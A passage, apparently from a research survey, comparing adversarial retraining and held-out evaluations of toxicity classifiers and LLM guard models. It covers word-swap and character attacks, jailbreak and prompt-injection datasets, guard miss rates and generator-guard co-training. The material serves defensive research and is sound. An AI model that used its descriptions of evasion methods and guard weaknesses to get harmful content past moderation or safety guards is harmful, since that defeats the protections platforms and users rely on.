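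It is harder to tell from their figures whether retraining made the model worse on ordinary tweets. BERT's accuracy on these fell from 91.5% to 91.2%, which is about 15 tweets in a test set of nearly 5,000 and well within chance. But more than 80% of the tweets in this dataset are offensive or hateful, so accuracy mostly reflects how well the model detects toxic posts. If all 15 extra errors were harmless tweets wrongly flagged, the false positive rate would have risen by nearly 2 percentage points. It could have risen further if the model had also caught more toxic tweets, because those gains would have hidden some of the new errors in the accuracy figure. People who mix Spanish into their English might be among those wrongly flagged, since all the generated tweets containing translated words were toxic.

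Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) describe the drawback more fully in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*. Their search attack, ToxicTrap, replaces words with near-synonyms or misspellings, starting with the words that most affect the classifier's score. They tried it on a BERT classifier trained on the same collection of tweets that Wang and colleagues used.

ToxicTrap succeeded on 72% of posts before the model was retrained on its output and on 11% afterward. This is a more demanding retest than MTTM's, because the program runs a new search for weaknesses in the retrained model instead of repeating fixed substitutions. The attacks that did succeed also took more effort, with the average number of queries per attack rising from 48 to 75 and the average share of words altered rising from 19% to 33%. Retraining did not hurt performance on ordinary tweets, where recall averaged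 over the three classes (harmless, offensive and hateful) went from 71% to 72%.

Training on a wider range of attacks gave more protection but reduced recall on ordinary tweets by more. Bespalov and colleagues trained another version on the output of five other attack programs. ToxicTrap then succeeded on only 6% of posts, but average recall on ordinary tweets fell to 64%. They call ToxicTrap an "unseen" attack for this version, but they also suggest that it may share underlying patterns with the five, so this is only a limited test of a held-out generator.

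Some of the lost performance may come from bad labels. In one example, ToxicTrap replaced a swear word in a complaint about a concert tour with "lousy". The classifier then classified the edited post as harmless, as most readers would, but ToxicTrap counted this as a successful attack. A model retrained on such cases learns to flag mild criticism, and a retest with ToxicTrap would count that as an improvement.

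In a 2025 comparison of defences for toxicity classifiers, retraining reduced accuracy on ordinary comments by much more. The researchers used a program that swaps words to attack two similar language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and the models' accuracy on the altered texts fell to about zero. They then trained both models on a mixture with one altered text for every three originals. On a set of human-written comments, accuracy on altered texts rose to 66% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, but accuracy on ordinary comments fell by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa.

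Only 7.9% of those ordinary comments were toxic, so even if RoBERTa had missed every toxic one, its remaining errors mean it wrongly flagged at least 9% of the harmless comments. That rate would be unworkable on a large platform. Two differences may help explain the contrast with the MTTM experiment. Generated cases made up a quarter of the training mixture here, compared with about 2% in MTTM, and the test set here consisted mainly of harmless comments, so false alarms had a large effect on accuracy. The altered texts also included harmless comments changed so that the model would flag them, so the gains on altered texts do not measure evasion alone.

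The best defence depended on the dataset. On the human-written comments, switching off two of the model's attention heads, components that relate the words of a text to one another, raised accuracy on altered texts to 66% for BERT and 73% for RoBERTa, and lowered accuracy on ordinary comments by at most 0.6 points. On a second dataset, of statements written by a language model, accuracy on altered texts with this method was only 29% and 30%. Retraining on altered texts did best on that dataset, at 45% and 59%, and slightly raised accuracy on ordinary texts. A developer therefore can't rely on someone else's experiment to predict how retraining will affect accuracy on ordinary texts, even for the same model and the same kind of attack.

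## Tests on perturbation attacks left out of training

A perturbation attack makes small edits to an example until the model's decision changes. Several studies train a model on one such attack and test it on another. A good result proves more when the two attacks are more different, but researchers sometimes call an attack "unseen" or "realistic" with little justification.

### Cheap attacks in training, costly attacks in the test

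Attacks that produce usable output are slow. Rewriting a Windows program and running it to confirm that it still works took about 45 seconds per example, while changing only the numbers a detector takes as input took 0.002 seconds. In a comparison of tweets, network traffic and malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore asked whether developers could train on the fast attacks and still gain protection against the slow ones.

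For text, the attack that needs little computation was DeepWordBug, which finds the words that most influence the model and changes letters in them ("pKorly executed comedy"). TextFooler and PWWS, which need more computation, replace influential words with near-synonyms ("faintly executed comedy"). The researchers trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for one pass on ordinary text and four passes on altered text.

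For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the attack that needed little compute was PGD, which adjusts the input features in whatever direction most misleads the model. The compute-heavy attack, FENCE, keeps the features consistent, so that total bytes still equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. For malware, the training attacks were PGD and two others that needed little compute, and the test attack was AIMED, which alters working programs.

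The table gives accuracy on altered examples. In the text rows, "costly attack" in training always means TextFooler.

| Test data and attack | No altered examples in training | Trained on cheap attack | Trained on costly attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
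| News stories, TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Three botnets, FENCE | 0% to 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% (PGD) | 95.2% |

Only the PWWS row tests an attack that was not used in training. Training on TextFooler, which swaps synonyms as PWWS does, added 26.5 points, and training on letter changes added 9.6. Generating four times as many of the easily generated examples did not eliminate the difference for text or for malware.

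The tweet figures have two weaknesses as evidence about moderation. The attacks altered inoffensive tweets as well as offensive ones, so the accuracy figures reflect false alarms as well as successful evasion. Training on letter changes also reduced accuracy on unaltered tweets from 81.0% to 77.1%, or about 52 more errors in 1,324 tweets, though Dyrmishi and colleagues call such effects negligible.

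### Direction, size and spread

To explain why protection was complete in one field and absent in another, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the attacks move an example. For text, they used the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that encodes a tweet just before the model classifies it. For traffic and malware, they used the input features.

They used cosine similarity to compare the directions in which the low-compute and high-compute attacks moved each original example. The similarity is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.92 for tweets, between 0.88 and 0.97 for the botnets, and only 0.39 for malware.

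Their measure of size, which they call aggressiveness, is

aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) ÷ D(x, xₙₙ)

where D is distance, x is the original example, x̂ is its altered version and xₙₙ is the nearest example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. At a value of 1, the attack has moved the example as far as that neighbour. For tweets, letter changes averaged 0.78 and synonym swaps 0.80. For malware, the cheap attacks averaged at most 0.02 and AIMED 42. A few extreme files may dominate AIMED's average, since the published table gives it a standard deviation of 0 and gives an impossible 629 to an attack whose mean is 0.02. The two were probably swapped.

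Spread is the sum of the distances from an attack's altered examples to their common centre. On offensive tweets, TextFooler's spread was about twice DeepWordBug's, and the researchers think this explains why training on letter changes gave only partial protection. But the sum also grows with the number of examples, so an attack that succeeds more often has a larger spread even if its results are no more scattered. On inoffensive tweets, the two attacks' spreads differed by only 6%.

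The account fits all three fields, but the researchers formed it after seeing the results, and three fields is a small sample. Their data do show that plausible training examples are neither necessary nor sufficient for protection. Training on PGD protected the botnet detectors although none of its examples followed the rules of real traffic. The examples from MoEvA2, one of the other malware attacks that take little compute, followed every rule the researchers had written down, but training on them left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly lower than before.

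### What counts as a realistic attack

Dyrmishi and colleagues call a text attack realistic if its output keeps the original's meaning, stays close to its wording, adds no grammatical errors and arouses no suspicion. In their tests, the proofreading program LanguageTool caught 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful attacks and 7.3% of TextFooler's.

People evading a filter often write text that a proofreader would reject. Wang and colleagues found no synonym swaps among the disguises in real messages, although their annotators would have noticed "suic1de" more easily than a well-chosen synonym. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) argue that word swaps are the implausible attack on social media, because finding a synonym that works requires knowledge of the training data or the model's inner workings, or unlimited access to its predictions, whereas anyone can insert an underscore. *SinoGlyphBench*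 (2026), a test set of disguised Chinese text, lists slang, odd spacing, emoji, sound-alikes and mixed scripts among users' methods. It treats a case as less informative once the visible text no longer supports the intended reading, so its standard is legibility rather than grammar.

By contrast, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey of the field, argues that misspellings hardly threaten real systems because readers and grammar checkers spot them easily, though it accepts them as training material. Cleaning the text before it reaches the classifier can undo some misspellings. But *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepWordBug, the least effective attack it tested, still succeeded 71% of the time against omni-moderation, OpenAI's newer moderation model.

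People also notice more errors in synonym-swapped text than a proofreading program does. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people reviews altered by nine word-swapping attacks. Participants judged 61.5% of TextFooler's texts and 65.5% of PWWS's to be computer-altered, against 21.4% of untouched reviews. Across all nine attacks, they saw new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the texts, while LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%. Most of TextFooler's output therefore fails the test of arousing no suspicion. The survey did not include letter changes, so it cannot show whether they would arouse less suspicion.

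The right standard depends on what the evader is trying to do. A phishing email has to pass as ordinary correspondence, so clumsy wording can defeat its purpose, but an abusive post only has to be understood. For abusive posts, DeepWordBug's letter changes may be closer to real evasion than TextFooler's synonym swaps. If so, the reverse experiment, training on synonym swaps and testing on letter changes, would be more useful for moderation. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report it, though Sinha and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's output did not help against attacks written by people.

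### TaeBench and its unseen attacks

*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) used far more attacks, running 25 attack recipes against three toxicity classifiers to collect 936,742 altered toxic texts. Twenty of the recipes are variants of ToxicTrap, and the other five include DeepWordBug, TextFooler and PWWS. Removing duplicates cut the collection almost in half, and filters for grammar, naturalness and toxicity reduced it to 264,672. The toxicity filter is meant to remove texts that are no longer toxic, such as one in which "incompetent idiots" running Seattle had become "capable geeks". In samples of 200, annotators judged 88.5% of the raw texts toxic and 94.2% of the filtered ones.

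The researchers then tried part of the collection on four existing moderation systems. Llama Guard, a guard model from 2023, had the highest miss rate, 77.2% on altered comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. It also missed 43.8% of the toxic comments in their original form, so much of that rate was not due to the alterations. OpenAI's moderation model of the time missed 24.1% of the originals and 21.7% of the altered comments. The comparison is rough because the altered comments come only from originals that the attacked classifiers had caught. NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5, missed only 8.9%, but it also flagged 60.3% of harmless comments that the recipes had altered to look toxic.

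In the retraining experiment, DistilBERT's miss rate on altered comments fell from 75.0% to 14.6%. Zhu and colleagues describe this as robustness to "unseen attacks", but they took the test comments from the same benchmark as the training comments and do not report leaving any of the 25 recipes out of training. The model was therefore tested on new texts altered by methods it had already seen.

The starting figure of 75.0% is also inflated. Two of the three classifiers that the recipes had attacked were DistilBERT models trained on the same Wikipedia data. Many test cases were therefore included because they had fooled a model very similar to the one being tested. For Detoxify, a separate toxicity classifier, the miss rate fell less, from 54.3% to 23.3%. The researchers did not run new attacks against either retrained model.

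Filtering made almost no difference to the gain. Training on the same number of unfiltered texts gave miss rates of 16.6% for DistilBERT and 22.9% for Detoxify. Filtering may still matter for measurement, since a benchmark with many harmless texts labelled toxic would give misleading miss rates.

Including altered harmless comments in the training data mattered more. After training on altered toxic comments, Detoxify wrongly flagged 23.0% of altered harmless ones, up from 1.6%. Adding altered harmless comments, repeated often enough to balance the toxic ones, reduced that rate to 4.0%, while the miss rate stayed at 22.9%. Detoxify had therefore learned to do more than flag anything that looked altered. But the false alarm figures appear to rest on only 126 texts, and DistilBERT still flagged 53.0% of altered harmless comments after the same training.

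### Leaving one attack out

A stricter design trains on every attack except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each attack. Eger and Benz used this design with character-level attacks such as removing vowels, inserting symbols and substituting look-alike characters. They trained RoBERTa on three tasks, including toxic comment detection. The table shows the average gain on altered text, in percentage points of the model's score on clean text.

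| Task | Trained on the tested attack | Trained on all the others | Trained on one other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 16 | 4 | 1 |

For toxic comments, training on the other attacks gave, on average, three quarters of the gain from training on the tested attack itself. This is encouraging for moderation, but adversarial training on a single attack also improved the score on unaltered toxic comments, so some of the gain may have little to do with disguise. The gain also varied widely between attacks. On heavily altered comments, it reached 29 points against look-alike characters, but there was no overall gain against attacks that remove the last letter of words.

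Eger and Benz published results for each pair of attacks only for part-of-speech tagging. For most attacks that remove or replace characters, training on one helped the model handle the others, while the two that shuffle letters formed a separate group. Training on any other single attack made the model slightly worse at handling sound-alike spellings. This may be a problem for moderation, since sound-alikes were the most common disguise in Wang and colleagues' sample. But the evidence is weak because the sound-alike generator often returned words unchanged, so the attack had little effect on the model to begin with.

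In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on three attacks (letter changes, synonym swaps and rewriting by a language model) and tested it on a fourth, ExplainDrive, which identifies the most influential parts of a text and alters them at several levels. The detector averages the scores of five models over several paraphrases of each post. On a set of tweets containing rumours, adversarial training lowered the success rate of ExplainDrive from 16.8% to 13.2%, and that of the attacks used in training from 13.6% to 10.6%. The reduction was about as large for ExplainDrive as for the other attacks, but it was small. ExplainDrive may also be less novel than it sounds, because it alters text at levels the training attacks had already covered.

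Most of the protection came from parts of the design other than adversarial training. The ExplainDrive attack succeeded against a single BERT model 75.0% of the time. Ordinary adversarial training reduced this to 63.4%, while averaging the model's scores over paraphrases reduced it to 31.9%.

Results from neighbouring fields show that the choice of left-out attack matters a great deal. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector of manipulated images on one attack. Its score (macro-F1, which balances missed attacks against false alarms) averaged 99% on close relatives of that attack but was 84% on a different kind of attack. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left out, in turn, each of four families of attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The detector caught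 at least 99.9% of every left-out family with no false alarms. The four families may be very similar. The harmless prompts for training and testing also came from a single pool, so the detector could have achieved the same result by learning any quirk that separates that pool from machine-made attacks.

### What machine attacks have in common

DeepWordBug, TextFooler, PWWS and ExplainDrive each look for the parts of a text that most affect the model's decision and then edit them. A model trained on one may learn to rely less on a few telling words, which would help against all four. If it does well on an attack left out of training, it has probably not just memorised one program's odd spellings, but it may still have learned patterns that are common to programs' edits and absent from people's writing.

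People usually choose what to disguise without seeing the model's score. They mask the slur they expect the filter to look for, which is often also the word that most affects the score, so their choices are likely to overlap somewhat with those of machine attacks. But they also use code words that their readers have learned from one another, and an attack that draws its synonyms from an existing vocabulary is unlikely to produce those.

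Failure on a left-out attack is just as hard to interpret, since a platform's users may write nothing like TextFooler's output. The measures of direction and size are one way to check how closely a left-out attack resembles real evasion. Dyrmishi and colleagues propose using them to steer a generator that needs little computation towards attacks captured in earlier attempts, but leave this to future work.

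## Tests of guard models on datasets left out of training

Leaving out a whole dataset is usually a harder test than leaving out one attack program, because a prompt collection from another team differs from the training data in topic, layout and labelling rules as well as in how harmful content is disguised. Researchers have run this test mostly on guard models, for which many public prompt collections exist. Most of their studies test only whether a guard trained on some collections works on others, but DARWIN also measures how much generated cases improve a guard.

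### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin compiled 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a forbidden request so that a chatbot will answer it) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email). The harmless prompts include office emails and everyday questions. Fomin's classifiers were linear probes, which are simple statistical models that classify a prompt using the numbers a language model computes internally while processing the prompt.

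Ordinary five-fold cross-validation splits the pooled data at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the probe on all the datasets but one and tests it on the one left out, so each test set is new to the probe. Eger and Benz used the same design but left out attacks instead of datasets.

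Fomin compared the two methods using the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the classification threshold changes. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Language model behind the probe | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
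|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B (Alibaba) | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B (Alibaba) | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Results for individual datasets varied far more, and cross-validation scores alone could not have predicted either the rise or the variation. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 99% of the prompts in InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at AI agents, but only 43% of those in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent prompts.

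Part of the gap may have causes other than shortcuts. Leaving out a dataset can remove a whole kind of attack from training. For example, almost all the attempts to extract a secret password from a chatbot came from one dataset, Mosscap, so a probe trained without it was tested on a new task as well as new wording. The pooled AUC also compares scores from separately trained probes. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, so a malicious prompt scored by one probe could rank below a harmless prompt scored by another, even if each probe ranked the prompts in its own test dataset well.

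These tests can make a model look too good if a similar dataset stays in training. When Fomin left out both collections of plain harmful requests at once, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To study what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal numbers as a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one prompt. People can often interpret these features. A probe trained on them gives each feature a weight, and Fomin measured how far that weight depends on any one dataset:

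r = the smallest value of (weight with one dataset left out ÷ weight with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the probe is trained on all the datasets. The weight is 1.9 without dataset A, 1.7 without B, and 0.3 without C. Dividing each by the full weight gives 0.95, 0.85 and 0.15, and the feature's coefficient retention is the lowest of these, 0.15. Most of the feature's apparent usefulness came from dataset C. Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts.

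By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 of 50 (44%) for Gemma, the two models with suitable autoencoders. Llama's share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

A feature can have low retention even though it detects a real attack. For example, a feature that detects attempts to extract a password would lose its weight if Mosscap were left out of training. Mosscap accounted for six of Llama's 14 shortcuts, more than any other dataset. But Fomin put the same instruction, containing the same password, in front of every Mosscap prompt, so some of those six features may have responded to that instruction rather than to the attacks.

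A separate classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% by guessing. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to label those prompts correctly. The probes could have used this shortcut, but these results don't show that they did. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features, the AUC hardly changed, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts caused the gap.

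Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. Their effects on overall performance ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. One remedy was a kind of "adversarial training" in which the model is trained so that a second classifier cannot tell which dataset a prompt came from. Unlike adversarial retraining, it adds no evasive content, so its gain of only 0.4 points is not evidence against retraining on generated cases.

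One remedy removed the information that best identified a prompt's source dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one left-out dataset but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Information about a prompt's source seems to overlap with information about whether the prompt is harmful, so removing the source information also damages the information about harm.

Some learned judgments carry over to unfamiliar datasets. *CorrectGuard* (2026) applied leave-one-dataset-out testing to models that predict when a guard's decision is wrong. On 11 of 13 left-out datasets, two of its three methods that learn from examples in the prompt did better than trusting the guard.

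### Public prompts and newly written ones

Developers seldom let outsiders retrain a finished guard model with a dataset left out, but outsiders can test it on newly written prompts, which cannot have been in its training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. All nine models in the published comparison were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate on public prompts, fell the most, from 91.0% to 33.8%. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard fell from 64.8% to 24.1%, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell the least, by 6.5 percentage points.

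These figures exaggerate the effect of novelty because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guard that never flagged anything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, a fall of 31 points even though its ability to detect harm had not changed.

Young also published each guard's accuracy on all the harmful prompts together, so recall on each set can be estimated. The table gives these estimates as ranges because it is unknown how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each guard got right.

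| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

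Llama Guard's 26-point drop in accuracy almost disappears, as does Granite Guardian's smaller drop. Llama Guard missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain large, so the guards that did best on public prompts lost much of their advantage.

One possible reason the guards did worse on the new prompts is memorisation, since the public test prompts, or others much like them, may have been in the training data. But many of the public prompts state a harmful aim openly, whereas Young wrote most of the new ones to look like ordinary business or research requests. The new prompts might therefore be harder to detect even for a guard that was not trained on any of the public ones.

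Difficulty made a large difference even among prompts that were public before Young's study. Across all the guards, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard test set, but 57% on jailbreaks that other researchers had collected online in 2022 and 2023. Young's new prompts were subtler than the old ones, so to separate novelty from difficulty, Young would have needed to compare new and old prompts that were equally subtle.

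*GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2, a detector of malicious prompts, had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on prompts from JailbreakBench. (F1 balances misses against false alarms.) *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation, but the detector probably scored zero because its developers had trained it to find prompt injections, while JailbreakBench's prompts are plain harmful requests. Fomin found that the same detector caught 74% of jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests.

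### How much difference does overlap make?

A more direct approach is to remove test prompts that resemble the training data and measure how far scores fall. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) did this in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. Their training set, WildGuardMix, and the test set, WildJailbreak, both draw on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They kept 412 test prompts that had little wording in common with the training set and used different kinds of disguise.

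Two guard models lost 1.6 and 2.7 points of F1 on this subset. Mohammad and Bayazıt state that these guards had no overlap with WildGuardMix, so their losses reflect the difficulty of the 412 prompts more than any effect of overlap. The six classifiers that the researchers had trained on WildGuardMix lost between 2.7 and 4.1 points. On average, they lost about 1.3 points more than the guards did, which is a rough estimate of the benefit of overlap.

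Even that estimate may be unreliable. The filter was supposed to keep the tenth of prompts with the least shared wording, but it kept 412, which is 19% of the 2,210 prompts in the WildJailbreak test set that other researchers use. The table also gives Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 96.4 on the full test set, which would require catching nearly all the malicious prompts. But in Fomin's tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 29% of the prompts in two jailbreak datasets. WildJailbreak was the larger of the two, so the model must have missed more than half of its prompts.

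*StepGuard* (2026) offers cleaner evidence that overlap between training and test data can be unimportant. It trains a guard model to check an AI agent's actions one step at a time. Retraining the guard without examples involving software tools very similar to those in the tests produced no systematic fall in performance.

Such filters detect shared wording or similar tools, but a new test prompt can still follow a pattern found in the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls this distributional contamination and notes that overlap checks miss it because no individual item has leaked. The 412 prompts still came from the same project as the rest of WildJailbreak, so a small loss on them is compatible with the larger losses Fomin reported when a whole dataset was left out of training.

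Changing the training dataset had a larger effect in Mohammad and Bayazıt's own experiments. When they trained their main classifier on Aegis instead of WildGuardMix, its F1 on HarmBench, which was left out of training in both cases, fell by 9 to 13 points, depending on the underlying language model. Performance on a left-out dataset can therefore depend heavily on the training dataset.

### DARWIN: a generator and a guard that change together

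In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on generated cases improves a guard model that is already good. They trained Qwen3Guard for 20 rounds. In each round, a generator rewrote harmful and harmless prompts, trying each one up to 20 times until the guard misjudged a rewrite. A separate language model discarded rewrites that changed the task or the correct label. The guard then trained on the remaining rewrites and the original prompts. During training, the generator's stock of rewriting strategies grew from 50 to 200, partly in response to the guard's decisions.

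The table shows recall on nine sets of harmful prompts before and after this training.

| Test set | Qwen3Guard | After DARWIN training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval | 52.0% | 90.0% | 38.0 |
| JailbreakHub | 80.4% | 95.2% | 14.8 |
| Semantic Router | 74.8% | 87.6% | 12.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.6% | 99.4% | 7.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 84.2% | 91.9% | 7.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 84.8% | 91.8% | 7.0 |
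| JailbreakBench | 98.0% | 100.0% | 2.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 98.4% | 99.7% | 1.3 |
| HarmBench | 98.2% | 99.0% | 0.8 |
| Average | 84.7% | 95.0% | 10.3 |

Recall rose on every test set. This is much better evidence of transfer than a retest on content from the same generator. S-Eval accounts for about two fifths of the average gain, which would be about 7 points without it. JailbreakHub is the most relevant to real evasion because it contains jailbreaks that people shared online.

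The guard does not seem to have achieved this by flagging more prompts of every kind. On all eight harmless test sets, it let through at least as many prompts as any other guard in the comparison. Six of those sets are easy because they contain ordinary quiz and reasoning questions. The hardest is the harmless part of JailbreakBench, where the final guard flagged 20% of prompts.

Harmless prompts made up 90% of the training examples. When Qi and colleagues trained the guard without them, it caught more harmful prompts but also flagged 42% of a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. It flagged 18.5% when trained with undisguised harmless prompts and 1.2% when trained with disguised ones.

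None of the training prompts came directly from the nine test sets. The harmful ones came from WildJailbreak and the harmless ones from OR-Bench, which collects prompts that guards tend to flag by mistake. But one test set, WildGuardTest, belongs to the same collection as WildGuardMix, which, like WildJailbreak, draws on WildChat. This overlap cannot explain the average gain, because the gain on WildGuardTest was smaller than average.

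JailbreakHub is a greater concern because the guard may have trained on reworked versions of some of its attacks. The generator collected strategies from public sources, including community discussions, and JailbreakHub's prompts also circulated publicly. Qi and colleagues kept HarmBench out of the generator's development, but they report no check for overlap between the guard's training data and its nine test sets. Any overlap with Qwen3Guard's original training data matters less, since it would have helped the guard both before and after retraining.

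The experiment also does not show how much of the gain came from the disguises. Half of the training examples were original, undisguised prompts, and Qi and colleagues do not report results for a guard trained on those alone. They do compare ways of generating the disguised prompts. Training on a fixed set from the final generator gave an average recall of 89.6%, compared with 95.0% for the full method, so generating new prompts aimed at the current guard's weaknesses added about 5 points.

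In a further test, the researchers held back whole families of attack from both the generator and the guard. They combined 30 strategies from those families with 100 harmful requests to make a fixed set of test prompts. A version of the guard saved early in training, when the generator had 50 strategies, missed 54% of these prompts, and the final guard still missed 26%. A guard trained throughout with the original 50 strategies missed 49%. The variety of training attacks therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of training. However, the researchers wrote the test attacks with software rather than collecting them from people.

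### Conversations with real users

ToxicChat, released in 2023, was an early attempt to test guards on real prompts from chatbot users. It contains about 10,000 exchanges from a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna, with separate labels for toxicity and jailbreaking. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) used a test portion in which 362 of 2,853 prompts were harmful.

Guards have often done worse on ToxicChat than on prompts written for benchmarks. The four guards in Mohammad and Bayazıt's comparison scored between 53 and 79 on ToxicChat, while two of them scored about 98 on HarmBench. These scores are not directly comparable. Most ToxicChat prompts are harmless, but HarmBench contains no harmless prompts, so false alarms cannot lower a guard's score there.

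Some of the apparent errors also come from the labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined cases where its verdict differed from ToxicChat's label and attributed many of them to a difference in what was being judged. For example, a jailbreak attempt that the chatbot refused is harmful if the label describes the user's intent, but harmless if it describes the outcome of the conversation.

ToxicChat is also no longer reliably left out of training. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) used it for both training and testing. A guard trained this way may score well because of its training on ToxicChat's prompts from Vicuna users rather than on generated cases.

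Later collections of conversations are much larger but have weaker labels. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered conversations from several chatbot services and measured toxicity with two automatic classifiers. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2.9% of user messages, compared with about 6% in WildChat and 3% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from 2023. The second classifier gave substantially different results. Such labels can roughly estimate prevalence, but a guard tested against them would be marked correct when it repeated the labeling classifier's mistakes, including missed evasive prompts.

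The users in these collections may also be unusual. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare chatbots, and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts are concentrated near the start. Some of those users were probably testing a chatbot's limits rather than seeking anything harmful.

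Real conversations make up only a small part of many current tests of evasion. For example, the adversarial test for *RealGuard* (2026) combines 2,210 prompts from WildJailbreak, 796 from WildGuardTest and 89 from ToxicChat. The ToxicChat prompts, which come from real users, are less than 3% of the total. If each prompt counts equally, a guard could fail on all of them and still score well overall.

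## Tests on attacks that people wrote against a model

Public test sets contain very little real evasion, so researchers have paid people to write the closest substitute, text meant to fool a particular model. Unlike an attack program, a person can invent a disguise, guess what the developers overlooked and judge whether the result still makes sense. To test directly whether generated attacks help, researchers can train one model on early human attacks and another on the same attacks plus generated ones, then compare the two on attacks that people wrote later.

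### Collecting attacks in rounds

*Dynabench* (2021) introduced an open web platform for collecting such attacks. A writer enters an example and immediately sees how the current model classifies it, and other people check the label. After each round, the researchers retrain the model on the new examples, so writers in the next round face a different model. The usual measure is the fooling rate, the share of entries that the model gets wrong.

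*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) had already used a similar cycle for offensive language. The people attacking its classifiers used less profanity than existing datasets contained and relied more on figurative language, negation and general knowledge. Programs that change letters or swap synonyms produce few attacks of this kind.

### Four rounds of hate speech

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) built a hate speech dataset over four rounds. They began with a RoBERTa classifier trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. Twenty trained annotators then produced about 10,000 entries per round. Just over half were hateful, and the rest were harmless entries that the model might wrongly flag.

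In the first round, the annotators followed their own ideas. In the second, they worked from a list of known weaknesses, and in the last two they took inspiration from real hateful content online but changed it substantially. From the second round on, half the entries were slightly edited copies of other entries with the opposite label, for example with an ethnic group replaced by "the local council".

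| Round | Fooling rate | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

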